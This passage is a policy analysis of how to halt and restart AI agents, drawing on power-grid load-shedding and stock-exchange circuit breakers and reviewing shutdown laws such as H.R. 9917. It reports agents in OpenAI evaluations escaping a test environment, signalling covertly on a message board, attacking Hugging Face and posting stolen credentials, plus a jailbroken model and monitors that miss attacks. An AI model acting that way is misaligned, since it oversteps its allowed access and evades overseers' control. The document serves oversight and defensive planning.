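| Require human approval | Lets the agents propose actions that a person must release | Harm that the person doesn't notice |
| Revert to an earlier model | Points the program at the previous version | Faults in the program, or in both models |
| Suspend | Halts all agents but keeps their keys and saved work | Instructions already sent; misuse of the keys |
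| Shut down | Halts all agents and revokes every key | Instructions already sent |

Suppose the payments firm's agents send 200 transfers an hour, and one in 100 goes to the wrong account. Throttling the agents to 50 transfers an hour would reduce the errors from two an hour to one every two hours. If all the errors involve accounts the firm has never paid before, the firm could instead remove the agents' permission to pay new accounts. That would stop the errors and leave most transfers unaffected.

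If the firm doesn't know what the errors have in common, it can require approval for each transfer. A trained reviewer can check 6.25 transfers an hour, so 200 an hour would need 32 reviewers. With only eight available, the firm would also have to limit the agents to 50 transfers an hour. Otherwise a queue would build up, and the reviewers would be tempted to approve transfers without reading them.

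The order of the stages depends on what went wrong. If the errors began on the day the firm changed models, the obvious first step is to revert to the earlier model. If an intruder has stolen the agents' keys, the firm should revoke them immediately, because suspending the agents would leave the keys usable.

#### What a provider or a government can separate

A partial cut is possible only if whoever orders it can tell dangerous uses from the others. Anthropic could restrict Claude Fable 5 by subject because its classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, as Perez describes. But it couldn't restrict the model by nationality, so the June 2026 order led to a total withdrawal. Providers could avoid such withdrawals by asking customers in advance what each account does, whether anyone supervises its agents, and whether an essential service depends on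 it.

To stop agents across a whole economy, a government might have to act on data centres. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes between the ability to restrict training new models, the ability to restrict further training of existing ones, and the ability to restrict inference, which means running a trained model. To stop agents already at work, a government needs to restrict inference. It could shut the chips off or let them run only certain verified tasks.

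Barnett and colleagues judged in 2025 that restrictions applied at the data centre faced no technological hurdles, but that those built into chips or applied through software lacked even working prototypes. If that is still true, a government would find it much easier to shut down a whole data centre than to stop only the dangerous work inside it.

### Ranking uses by hazard and cost

When a deployer, provider or government can separate its agents into groups, it can start with the group whose shutdown removes the most hazard for each dollar of collateral cost. Hazard here means the expected harm if the danger is real. In the earlier example, a full shutdown cost $2 billion and would prevent $8 billion of harm. Suppose the agents fall into three groups, with these invented shares:

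| Group | Share of hazard | Share of cost | Hazard removed per unit of cost | Stopping threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended agents with outside access | 60% | 15% | 4.0 | 6.25% |
| Agents whose actions await approval | 30% | 35% | 0.86 | 29% |
| Agents in essential services | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | None |

Stopping the first two groups removes 90% of the hazard for half the cost. The last column applies the threshold formula to each group. For example, stopping the unattended agents costs $300 million and would prevent $4.8 billion of harm, so it is worthwhile if the danger is more than 6.25% likely. Stopping the agents in essential services costs $1 billion and would prevent only $800 million of harm, so it isn't worthwhile even if the danger is certain.

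The ranking can change the decision. At a 10% probability of harm, a government that could only stop all the agents or none would leave them running, because the threshold for a full shutdown is 25%. With the ranking, it would stop the unattended agents. At 30%, a full shutdown would meet the threshold, but stopping only the first two groups would be better still.

A deployer can estimate the cost shares by asking users what they would lose, as planners do to estimate the value of lost load. The hazard shares are harder to estimate because there may be no past accidents to count. For these, the deployer can consider the worst plausible action of each group, how likely it is, and how many people it would affect. The estimates only need to rank the groups correctly. If the unattended agents carried 30% of the hazard instead of 60%, stopping them would still remove two units of hazard per unit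 of cost, and the deployer should probably still stop them first.

### Where agents differ from a power grid

#### No single signal

Frequency is close to an ideal warning signal because it is nearly the same everywhere on a grid, anyone with a meter can read it, and it shows whether a cut was large enough. When ERCOT's operators ordered 3,500 MW of cuts at 1:55 a.m., they could watch the frequency recover within minutes.

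Agents have no such number. Error rates, customer complaints and spending could all look normal while an agent copies confidential files. A deployer that has removed one permission may not know whether it has solved the problem or only stopped the part it could see, so it needs a check suited to the suspected fault. If the payments firm suspects a leak, it could add invented customers to its database, each with an email address that appears nowhere else. If mail arrives at one of these addresses after the cut, the data may still be leaking, or an outsider may be using data stolen earlier. Mail to customers added after the cut would show that the leak is continuing. If no mail arrives, data may still be leaking, because a thief might not write to anyone for months.

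The Iberian blackout shows the risk of relying on a single measurement, even an accurate one. The relays measured frequency correctly, but the underlying problem was voltage.

#### Essential agents may be the most dangerous

Grid operators can protect a hospital without making a shortage harder to relieve, because cutting one megawatt from a shopping centre helps just as much as cutting one from the hospital. An AI agent, however, may be essential because it can change drug doses or operate a water plant, and that same access makes it dangerous.

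Suppose the agents in essential services carry 60% of the hazard, the unattended agents 30%, and those awaiting approval 10%, while the costs stay the same. The original order of cuts would now remove only 40% of the hazard for half the cost. It would be better to stop the unattended agents first and then those in essential services, which would remove 90% of the hazard for 65% of the cost.

Few officials would want to stop a hospital's agents before an advertising agency's, but they can often avoid that choice by protecting the hospital's services rather than its agents. If pharmacists and fixed rules can maintain the minimum service, the hospital can stop the agent that changes doses. Otherwise, the agent could propose doses for a pharmacist to approve. An agent that only alerts nurses can stay on because it can do little damage.

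#### A fault that every copy shares

Cutting a tenth of the demand on a grid removes a tenth of the load. Stopping a tenth of the agents may remove hardly any of the danger if all of them run on the same faulty model and one is enough to cause a disaster. If each of n agents independently has a probability q of causing it, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 1,000 agents and a q of 1%, a disaster is almost certain. Stopping 900 of the agents still leaves a 63% chance, and stopping 990 leaves almost 10%. Partial cuts work much better when q is tiny. At 0.001%, stopping 900 of the 1,000 agents reduces the chance of disaster from about 1% to 0.1%, nearly in proportion to the cut in agents.

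Partial cuts also work when each agent does limited damage, such as sending a few payments to the wrong account. The ranking above assumes that hazard adds up across agents in this way. Before using it, a decision-maker should ask whether the agents left running could cause the whole harm by themselves. If agents can exchange messages, those left running may be able to take over the work of those that were stopped, even when each does limited damage.

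#### Harm that spreads between stages

Each stage takes time to carry out and more time to check, and if it doesn't work, the harm continues. Suppose the danger is real. A partial cut costs A and has a probability w of ending the harm. If it fails, a full shutdown follows d hours later at a total cost of C, and each hour of delay has added g dollars of harm. Trying the partial cut first is worthwhile if

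w × (C − A) > (1 − w) × g × d

Suppose C is $2 billion, A is $300 million and g is $300 million an hour. If the partial cut has a 60% chance of working, it is worth trying as long as the result is clear within eight and a half hours, but at a 10% chance the limit falls to 38 minutes. Five unpromising stages in a row could easily do more damage than the shutdown they were meant to avoid.

The limit is shorter still if the harm grows. If an agent has taken over ten accounts and the number doubles every half-hour, it will control 320 after five half-hour stages that fail to stop it. Texas relays handle rapid failures by cutting larger blocks of demand as the frequency falls, and a deployer can similarly skip stages when an early one has no effect.

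### When to stop everything at once

For a grid, a complete blackout is the disaster that load-shedding is supposed to prevent. For agents, a complete stop can be the remedy, and it is better than a staged one in several situations:

- A single agent could cause the whole harm, and every copy may have the fault.
- Nobody can tell which agents are affected, or check whether a partial cut has worked.
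- The harm is spreading faster than people can carry out and check a stage.
- The agents are evading restrictions or helping one another to do so.
- A full shutdown costs little more than the partial cut, because few people depend on the remaining agents or good fallbacks are ready.

If a partial cut wouldn't help, a shutdown must be worth the cost of stopping everything, which puts the threshold at 25% in the $2 billion example. At a probability of 10%, the government would leave the agents running while it looked for better evidence or a cheaper way to stop them. At 60%, it should stop them all, including those in essential services, which would have stayed on under the ranking. That group accounted for only 10% of the hazard in the ranking, but if any surviving copy could cause the disaster, stopping only the other two groups would achieve very little.

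A full stop can also exempt agents that don't share the fault. If the danger comes from one model, a hospital's agents on an unrelated model can keep working, provided somebody has checked that they have no connection to the faulty agents. If nobody has checked, the hospital has to either trust an unverified exemption or have its pharmacists take over the work.

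## Setting triggers, time limits and restart rules, as stock exchanges do

In 2010 Europe's aviation regulators had to decide when to reopen airspace while airlines were losing money every day. Stock exchanges avoid this kind of pressure by setting rules in advance. Their circuit breakers halt trading automatically, for a set time, when prices move past a set limit. Deployers, providers and governments could write similar rules for AI agents.

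### How US exchanges halt and reopen trading

The market-wide circuit breaker follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Every second, a computer compares the index with the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

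The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advice from large trading firms, describes how trading resumes. Traders can usually enter and cancel orders during the halt. The exchange that lists a stock then holds an auction, which matches the queued orders at a single price. Other exchanges don't trade the stock until the listing exchange has reopened it.

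A separate rule for single stocks covers rises as well as falls. *Measures Address Market Volatility*, an explainer from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), says that each stock may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The width of the band depends on the stock and starts at 5%. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes while other stocks keep trading.

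### Triggers that were too low, too high or too close together

US exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day, and they have moved the triggers several times since. On October 27, 1997, a fall of 4.54% stopped trading for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the index passed the second trigger, at about 7%, and the market closed for the day. SEC staff pointed out that the Dow had fallen as far as the first trigger on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges raised that trigger to 10%.

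The 10% trigger proved too high on May 6, 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% in 13 minutes and rebounded almost as fast. Some shares traded for a penny. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because the crash began at 2:32 p.m. and the trigger didn't apply after 2:30. The exchanges later lowered the trigger to 7% and extended the hours when it applied.

They also began to halt any stock that moved 10% within five minutes. According to Moise (2023), this rule halted large stocks too often, sometimes because of erroneous trades, and the reopening auctions worked poorly. The price bands replaced it from 2013. But on August 24, 2015, exchanges paused individual stocks and funds 1,278 times, although the S&P 500 fell by less than 6% and the market-wide breaker was never triggered. Many of these securities had trouble reopening. A fund is hard to price while some of its stocks aren't trading,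 so one pause can make another more likely. Stopping one agent could likewise make further stops more likely if other agents need its output.

#### China in January 2016

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. According to Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, the first halt came on January 4 at 1:12 p.m., and the market closed at 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed. On January 7, trading stopped at around 9:42 a.m. DW reported that the index's move reached 7% one minute after trading resumed, and HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016) gives 9:58 as the time of the final halt.

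China's regulator suspended the circuit-breaker rule that evening. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that the regulator's spokesman said the breaker wasn't the main reason for the slump but did more harm than good. Analysts blamed triggers that were too low and too close together. The American triggers of 1997 had the same faults, which US exchanges corrected in 1998.

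#### Four halts in March 2020

The US breaker fired four times in ten days at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic:

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The mechanism worked, in that more than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The MWCB Working Group concludes that the halts appear to have calmed the market without doing harm, citing steadier prices after each reopening. But nobody knows how prices would have moved without a halt, and the exchanges were judging their own rule. Hui Chen, a finance professor quoted by MIT Sloan, saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working before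 the halts and thought it would probably have been fine without them. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that volatility rose just after trading resumed, but so did purchases of the stocks that had fallen most.

### The rush before an expected halt

A circuit breaker may itself bring on a trading halt, which is known as the magnet effect. Investors who fear that they will soon be unable to sell may sell at once, which pushes the price towards the trigger and frightens others. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how the effect can arise even if nobody panics. Investors can't respond to news during a halt, so shares are riskier to hold. As a halt gets closer, investors will hold them only at a lower price. Whether the breaker still does more good than harm depends on how much of the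 trading is irrational speculation and how much is a sensible way to share risk.

The evidence for a magnet effect is divided. Chen and colleagues examined S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and found that prices became more volatile, and sharp falls more likely, as the market approached a trigger. Falling markets tend to be volatile anyway, so a magnet effect is hard to isolate. WFE, the exchanges' industry group, found that traders held back just before the March 2020 halts instead of rushing to trade. The MWCB Working Group also saw no magnet effect, partly because the index kept falling past the 7% trigger after the halts. That argument is weak, since the effect concerns what happens before a trigger is reached. On three of the four days with halts, the index had fallen 7% within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush.

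*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the Chinese halts increased volatility and delayed the market's adjustment to new information. A magnet effect therefore seems most likely where the next trigger is near and would close the market for a long time.

#### What deployers might do

Deployers who expected a shutdown could behave like these investors. In a hypothetical case, a provider announces that it will halt its agents for a day once customers have reported 100 serious faults. The agents take 100,000 actions an hour and one in 10,000 goes wrong, so customers report ten faults an hour. After 80 reports, the halt is two hours away. Deployers bring forward the next day's payments, which doubles the agents' activity and therefore the rate of reports. The halt then comes after one hour instead of two and leaves more tasks half-finished.

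The provider could prevent this by basing the trigger on the share of actions that go wrong, which stays at one in 10,000 however busy the agents are. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* similarly proposes basing market halts on volatility instead of the price level, which should weaken the magnet effect.

Some early reactions would be useful, such as starting a fallback or giving the agents no more long tasks. But a deployer that depends on the agents might hide the danger by no longer reporting faults, to keep the count below 100. The provider therefore also needs a measure that doesn't rely on customers' reports. A short first halt gives people less reason to rush or conceal faults than a day's closure does. All this is extrapolation from markets. The withdrawal of Fable 5 doesn't test it, because customers had no time to prepare.

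### Knight Capital and the duty to have a stop

On August 1, 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. It had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated old code that kept sending orders to the market after customers' requests had been met. Knight made about four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Its staff looked for the cause while the system kept running, and they spread the fault to all eight servers by removing the new software from the seven where it worked.

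If the loss built up evenly, it grew by about $10 million a minute, and a stop after five minutes would have limited it to roughly $50 million. The market-wide breaker did not help because the S&P 500 barely moved. Only Knight could have noticed the fault quickly and cut off its own orders.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required Knight, as a US broker with direct access to an exchange, to have automatic controls that block apparently mistaken orders and any that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must manage these controls itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight had set a limit for the account where the unwanted trades accumulated but hadn't connected that limit to anything that would stop them. In 2013 the SEC fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the rule.

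A deployer can build the same kind of limit into the program that holds the agents' keys. The invented payments firm normally sends 200 transfers an hour, so its program could refuse to send more than 400 an hour, and this would work even if nobody knew the cause of the increase. Microsoft's *Incident response AI systems* advises organisations to have at least one way to contain an incident within 60 minutes, without waiting to find the root cause. That is a reasonable target for a person, but Knight's entire loss happened in less than 60 minutes.

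### Choosing what triggers a halt

Chen advises regulators to look for direct evidence that a market has stopped working, since a price can fall for good reasons. Similarly, an agent may be busy or expensive because customers need it. Signs that it has exceeded its task are better triggers. The payments firm might choose these:

| Signal | Automatic response | Who may lift it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 400 transfers in an hour | Hold further transfers | Duty manager, after checking a sample |
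| More than one in 200 transfers goes to the wrong account | Block payments to new accounts | Payments team, once it has found the cause |
| An agent tries to use a key it was never given | Revoke that agent's keys | Security staff |
| An agent tries to alter its own logs | Stop every agent on that program | Security staff and a senior manager |

Governments can also set triggers. Barnett and colleagues suggest defining measurable AI capabilities, such as the ability to self-copy without help, that would trigger a set response like halting development.

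The measurements used for a trigger have to stay reliable during the fault they are meant to detect. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group recommended that a separate organisation calculate the S&P 500 as a backup, so that the breaker wouldn't depend on one source. The payments firm could use the bank's records to count transfers, since the firm's agents can't edit them.

An automatic response is also faster and more consistent than a manual one. CME, the main US futures exchange, halted its contracts by hand in March 2020 after hearing about each breach on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts.

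### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule that makes stopping the default. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the monitoring that supports this rule. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concerning finding.

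If OpenAI's system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. They may end the experiment at once, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says it is also building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page. Its eventual goal, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

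#### Why a default to stop counters hesitation

People who fear blame for a false alarm tend to wait for more evidence while the system keeps running. Under OpenAI's rule, the person who wants to keep the system running must show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A responder who pauses the system after that is following procedure, and so has less reason to fear blame.

The default suits activities where a pause does little harm. If "conclusively" means at least 99% sure, the rule requires a pause whenever the danger is more than 1% likely. By the threshold formula, that is right only if the pause does no more than 1% of the harm it would prevent. OpenAI's rule covers its own training and evaluations, where the main loss from a pause is researchers' time and computing capacity. A hospital could apply the default to a narrower measure than a full stop, such as removing the agents'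 permission to change doses.

#### What the rule leaves open

The alert and the check could take an hour, and agents can do a lot in that time. On July 11, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 and posted stolen credentials to their message board at 05:04. The rule therefore works only if the alarm comes well before the worst step. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after studying what the agents had done, and a new kind of attack might be harder to spot.

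Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says that a model's chain of thought doesn't always reflect its real aims. OpenAI says it designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their aims. Monitors also miss attacks. According to Axios, Anthropic tested a monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time.

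Staff may also be too quick to call an alarm false, especially if the pause would delay their own work. Somebody whose work would not be delayed should make that decision, and the organisation should later check a sample of the dismissed alarms.

### A budget for false alarms

A trigger that never gives a false alarm is probably not sensitive enough. An organisation can decide how many false alarms it will accept each year and set the trigger accordingly.

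Suppose the payments firm has to choose between two triggers. The sensitive one fires when payments match no invoice. It gives 20 false alarms a year, and staff can clear each in 30 minutes. The other fires after a cluster of customer complaints. It gives one false alarm a year, but staff need two days to investigate it. A real fault occurs every two years on average and costs $50,000 an hour. The sensitive trigger detects it after one hour and the other after ten.

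Each hour of a halt costs the firm $3,500, and each halt leaves half-finished payments that cost $12,000 to check. The two-day halt also drives away shops worth $20,000.

| Yearly figures | Frequent short halts | Rare long halts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours lost to false alarms | 10 | 48 |
| Cost of lost work | $35,000 | $168,000 |
| Cost of checking half-finished payments | $240,000 | $12,000 |
| Shops that leave | None | $20,000 |
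| Harm before a real fault is detected | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $450,000 |

The sensitive trigger costs less overall, but its false alarms cost more than those of the less sensitive trigger ($275,000 against $200,000), even though they stop the agents for far less time. Most of the $275,000 is spent on cleaning up after each halt. If the program winds tasks down properly and the cost of each clean-up falls to $1,000, the total drops to $80,000 for the sensitive trigger but only to $439,000 for the less sensitive one. A firm that wants a sensitive trigger should therefore first make sure that its program winds tasks down properly.

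The budget also determines how accurate the trigger has to be. At 200 transfers an hour, the firm makes about 1.75 million a year. To keep false alarms to 20 a year, the trigger can wrongly flag only about one transfer in 88,000.

Even then, only one alarm in 41 is real, and staff who have dismissed 40 false alarms in a row may dismiss the real one too. The firm can plant a few invented faults each year to see whether staff still recognise them. It can also start with a strict trigger and relax it as evidence accumulates. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company did this with a monitor for long-running agents. The first version was deliberately cautious, and users could resume sessions it had paused by mistake. OpenAI then adjusted the monitor to interrupt less often.

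### How long a halt can last

The comparison with stock exchanges is more useful for triggers than for time limits. A shareholder owns the same shares after a 15-minute trading halt as before it. Some investors lose a chance to sell, but the halt doesn't leave a sale half-done. Stopped agents leave work undone, and the harm grows until someone else does the work.

Fifteen minutes can be enough for a market because the delay itself may help by giving buyers time to study the news and place orders. A faulty agent will still be faulty after 15 minutes, so agents shouldn't restart merely because time has run out. The time limit should instead force a decision to restart, narrow the halt or move the work to a fallback.

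The time limit on a halt depends on the most urgent function that has no working fallback. At the payments firm, serious harm begins after two hours without fraud screening. If restarting takes 30 minutes, somebody has to decide whether to restart within 90 minutes of the halt. An automatic halt at 3 a.m. is therefore safe only if a fallback also starts automatically, or if somebody on call can decide in time.

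### What evidence allows a restart

Perez found that none of the 40 AI governance instruments he surveyed fully explains when a stopped system may resume. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows the danger of restarting on too little evidence.

By July 4 the agents had overloaded Artifactory, the shared store of software components through which they exchanged messages, and it failed. The security team blocked one route to administrator access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store. The cybersecurity evaluations then resumed. In late May another team had noticed an agent using the message board, but the leaders of the response didn't know about the board or understand what the messages meant. They had fixed the weaknesses they knew of, but the agents were still inclined to look for others.

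The rebuilt store came online early on July 6. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but the agents got through on July 8, almost 47 hours after the rebuild, and went on to attack Hugging Face. A day without trouble would therefore have been poor evidence that the fix had worked.

OpenAI gathered better evidence in an earlier case, when it paused a model that had worked around its restrictions during internal use. The model had once spent an hour finding a way out of its test environment to post its results on a public website. OpenAI turned such failures into tests and replayed some of the original situations with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored access for a limited group. The replays were imperfect because a model may act differently the second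 time.

A deployer could require the following before it restarts its agents:

- Staff have found the cause, or have removed the access that made the harm possible.
- The agents behave properly in a replay of the original failure and in variations that the people who made the fix haven't seen.
- The monitor detects the fault when staff reproduce it on purpose.
- Somebody has accounted for every half-finished task.
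- The person who approves the restart doesn't lose money while the agents are off.

#### How many clean results are enough

If a system completes n independent tasks without a fault, its true fault rate is probably below

3 / n

with about 95% confidence. Suppose the payments firm stopped its agents because one transfer in 100 went to the wrong account. After 300 correct transfers in a row, it can be fairly sure that the rate is now lower than that. To show that it is below one in 10,000, the firm would need 30,000 correct transfers, which take more than six days at full speed.

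This helps only with faults that occur at random. An agent that misbehaves only when a task proves impossible could complete 30,000 easy transfers without a mistake. In OpenAI's incident, 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved. A restart test should therefore include the conditions that led to the fault.

### Restarting in steps

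The firm can collect this evidence while it restores the service. It might start with 20 transfers an hour, a tenth of the normal number, and have a person approve each one. Completing 300 correct transfers would take 15 hours. It could then let the agents send 100 an hour without approval, and return to full speed after 3,000 more without a fault, which would take another 30 hours. Its fallbacks would have to handle the remaining transfers for almost two days.

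OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale. After the July incident, it first restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided which types of work could resume. It moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. In August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller ones. Anthropic also restored access to Mythos 5 for selected US organisations before it restored Fable 5 for everyone.

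Exchanges now test how they restart trading as well as how they halt it. While preparing for a test in 2019, they found that they had different plans for reopening the day after a 20% fall. They have since agreed on one procedure.

#### The surge of queued work

Work that has waited in a queue may no longer be wanted. A customer may have paid another way, or a supplier may have cancelled an order. Before releasing its queue, the payments firm should check for such changes and put the most urgent work first.

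A provider faces a larger surge because all its customers return together. Suppose that after a six-hour halt, every deployer tries to run its agents at twice the normal speed, but the provider can handle only 20% more than its usual load. It would have to refuse 40% of the requests, and programs that retried would add to the load. The provider could instead limit each customer to 120% of its normal use, which would clear the backlog in 30 hours. It could also give hospitals and other essential services a larger share at first, and let customers back in groups so that they don't all arrive in the same minute.

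The surge can also set off the trigger again. If the payments firm releases 2,000 waiting transfers at once, its limit of 400 an hour will stop the agents within minutes. Raising the limit would remove a safeguard just when the original fault is most likely to return, so the firm should keep the limit and release the queue slowly enough to stay below it.

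## What the law asks of those who order a shutdown and those who depend on agents

Providers and deployers can write their own rules for stopping and restarting agents, but few laws require them to. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop a system or to be able to stop it. Only three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, concern systems already running. The United States has no such law, so the government had to use export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

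### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July 2026 to fill this gap. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists 12 cosponsors, ten Democrats and two Republicans. The latest joined on October 19, when the bill was still in committee.

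#### Who is covered

The bill applies to a company that runs a covered AI system, or a product containing one, and offers it to others. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. DHS would update these definitions every year.

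Almost every deployer falls outside the bill's requirements. A hospital that uses agents on its own wards doesn't sell them, so the bill doesn't require it to have a fallback or give it a say when the agents stop. A developer that lets anyone download its model is probably exempt too, unless it also earns $500 million from hosting it.

#### What triggers an order

DHS could act only after a "covered incident", which means that one of these things has happened outside structured testing:

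- Someone or something has interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system has done something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The system has hidden a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system has pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

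Only the second of the four requires any harm, so a fairly minor act of disobedience could qualify. But DHS couldn't act until one of the four had occurred, however alarming the forecast.

According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill addresses the problems behind both the Fable 5 withdrawal and the attack on Hugging Face, but neither incident clearly fits. In June, researchers tricked Fable 5 into helping with a task its safeguards should have blocked, which is different from a model pursuing its own goal. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, and the bill excludes tests. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so DHS could argue that the agents left the test when they reached the open internet, but a court might have to decide.

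#### What an order can do and what it has to weigh

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system's output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. DHS could order any of these steps. Suspending one account or pattern of use would do the least collateral damage, because it would spare customers whose agents are behaving properly.

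When DHS wrote the rules on these capabilities, it would have to consider requiring gentler measures too, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But DHS could still decide to require none of this, and the duty to consider it applies to the general rules, not to an emergency order.

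The bill requires an emergency order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which covers the danger but not the harm caused by the shutdown itself. In the earlier example, wider reliance on the agents made a shutdown so much more harmful that the threshold for stopping them rose from 1% to 25%. Read literally, the bill would allow the same order in both cases because the incident is the same. A court might decide that "proportionate" includes harm to bystanders, but an official with an hour to decide would benefit from clearer wording.

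The bill could require DHS to ask which essential services use the system and to give them extra time when the danger allows it. It should not forbid a shutdown until every dependent operation has moved to a backup, because one unprepared deployer could then block an urgent stop.

#### Notice, appeals and penalties

A company that receives an order must preserve the system's weights and operating records and confirm to DHS that it has complied. It must also tell operators and users, "to the extent practicable", about the order and how it might affect them. The notice may arrive after the agents have stopped, and it may not reach people who depend on the system indirectly. The hypothetical payments firm would hear from the provider of its own agents, but nobody would have to tell it that its identity-check service was about to fail as well.

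The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS then has five days to answer. If DHS doesn't answer, the request fails. The order stays in force throughout, so the company could wait seven days for a reply. The payments firm's longest time limit is three days, so it would pass all of its limits during that wait. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

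Keeping the order in force during an appeal is reasonable, since dangerous agents could otherwise run for another week. The more serious problem for deployers is that the bill gives only the company a right to appeal. A hospital that relied on the system might be harmed more than the company by the shutdown, but it would have no right to a hearing.

The bill also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for a restart. Perez recommends that an order expire after a short period unless the government shows again that it is necessary. He also recommends that each order state the conditions for a restart and who can certify that they have been met. H.R. 9917 would require DHS to report to Congress on the incident, the actions it ordered and its reasons, but not on the losses the shutdown caused. Officials considering a later shutdown would therefore have no better estimate of the likely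 losses.

DHS could fine a company up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and up to $2 million a day for other violations. If a provider earned $60 million a day from a model, it might lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. DHS could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

### How other laws and bills treat the cost of stopping

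California's legislature passed a similar bill, S.B. 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to stop training and shut down the model and every modified copy under their control, and to describe in advance when they would do so. As Perez notes, a developer carrying out a shutdown would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

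S.B. 1047 required the developer to weigh the collateral cost at the time of a shutdown, whereas H.R. 9917 requires nobody to do so. But a developer loses revenue when its model stops and may bear little of the harm if it keeps running, so it could have used the requirement as an excuse to delay. It would be safer to give the duty to a public authority with no money at stake.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include some used in critical infrastructure, to design them so that a human overseer can halt them "in a safe state". Perez notes that the Act doesn't define this state or say how to reach it. Stopping the hospital agent from the opening section after it had cancelled one prescription but before it had entered the next would halt the agent but leave the patient unsafe. A provider could design for this only if it knew how the hospital used the agent.

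European authorities cannot operate the stop mechanism themselves. A deployer that believes a high-risk system has become dangerous must suspend its use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities. The European Commission can make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict or withdraw it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act mentions backup plans only as something providers "may" use.

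The duty to provide a stop can also pass to a company that might be unable to stop the system alone. A bank that puts its own name on a high-risk system or modifies it substantially takes over the provider's duties for that system, even if another company still runs the model.

South Korea lets the head of any central government agency order an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient of the order must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. A water utility might argue that its customers would lose their supply, but refusing would be a risk because the provision is unclear on whether that counts as good cause.

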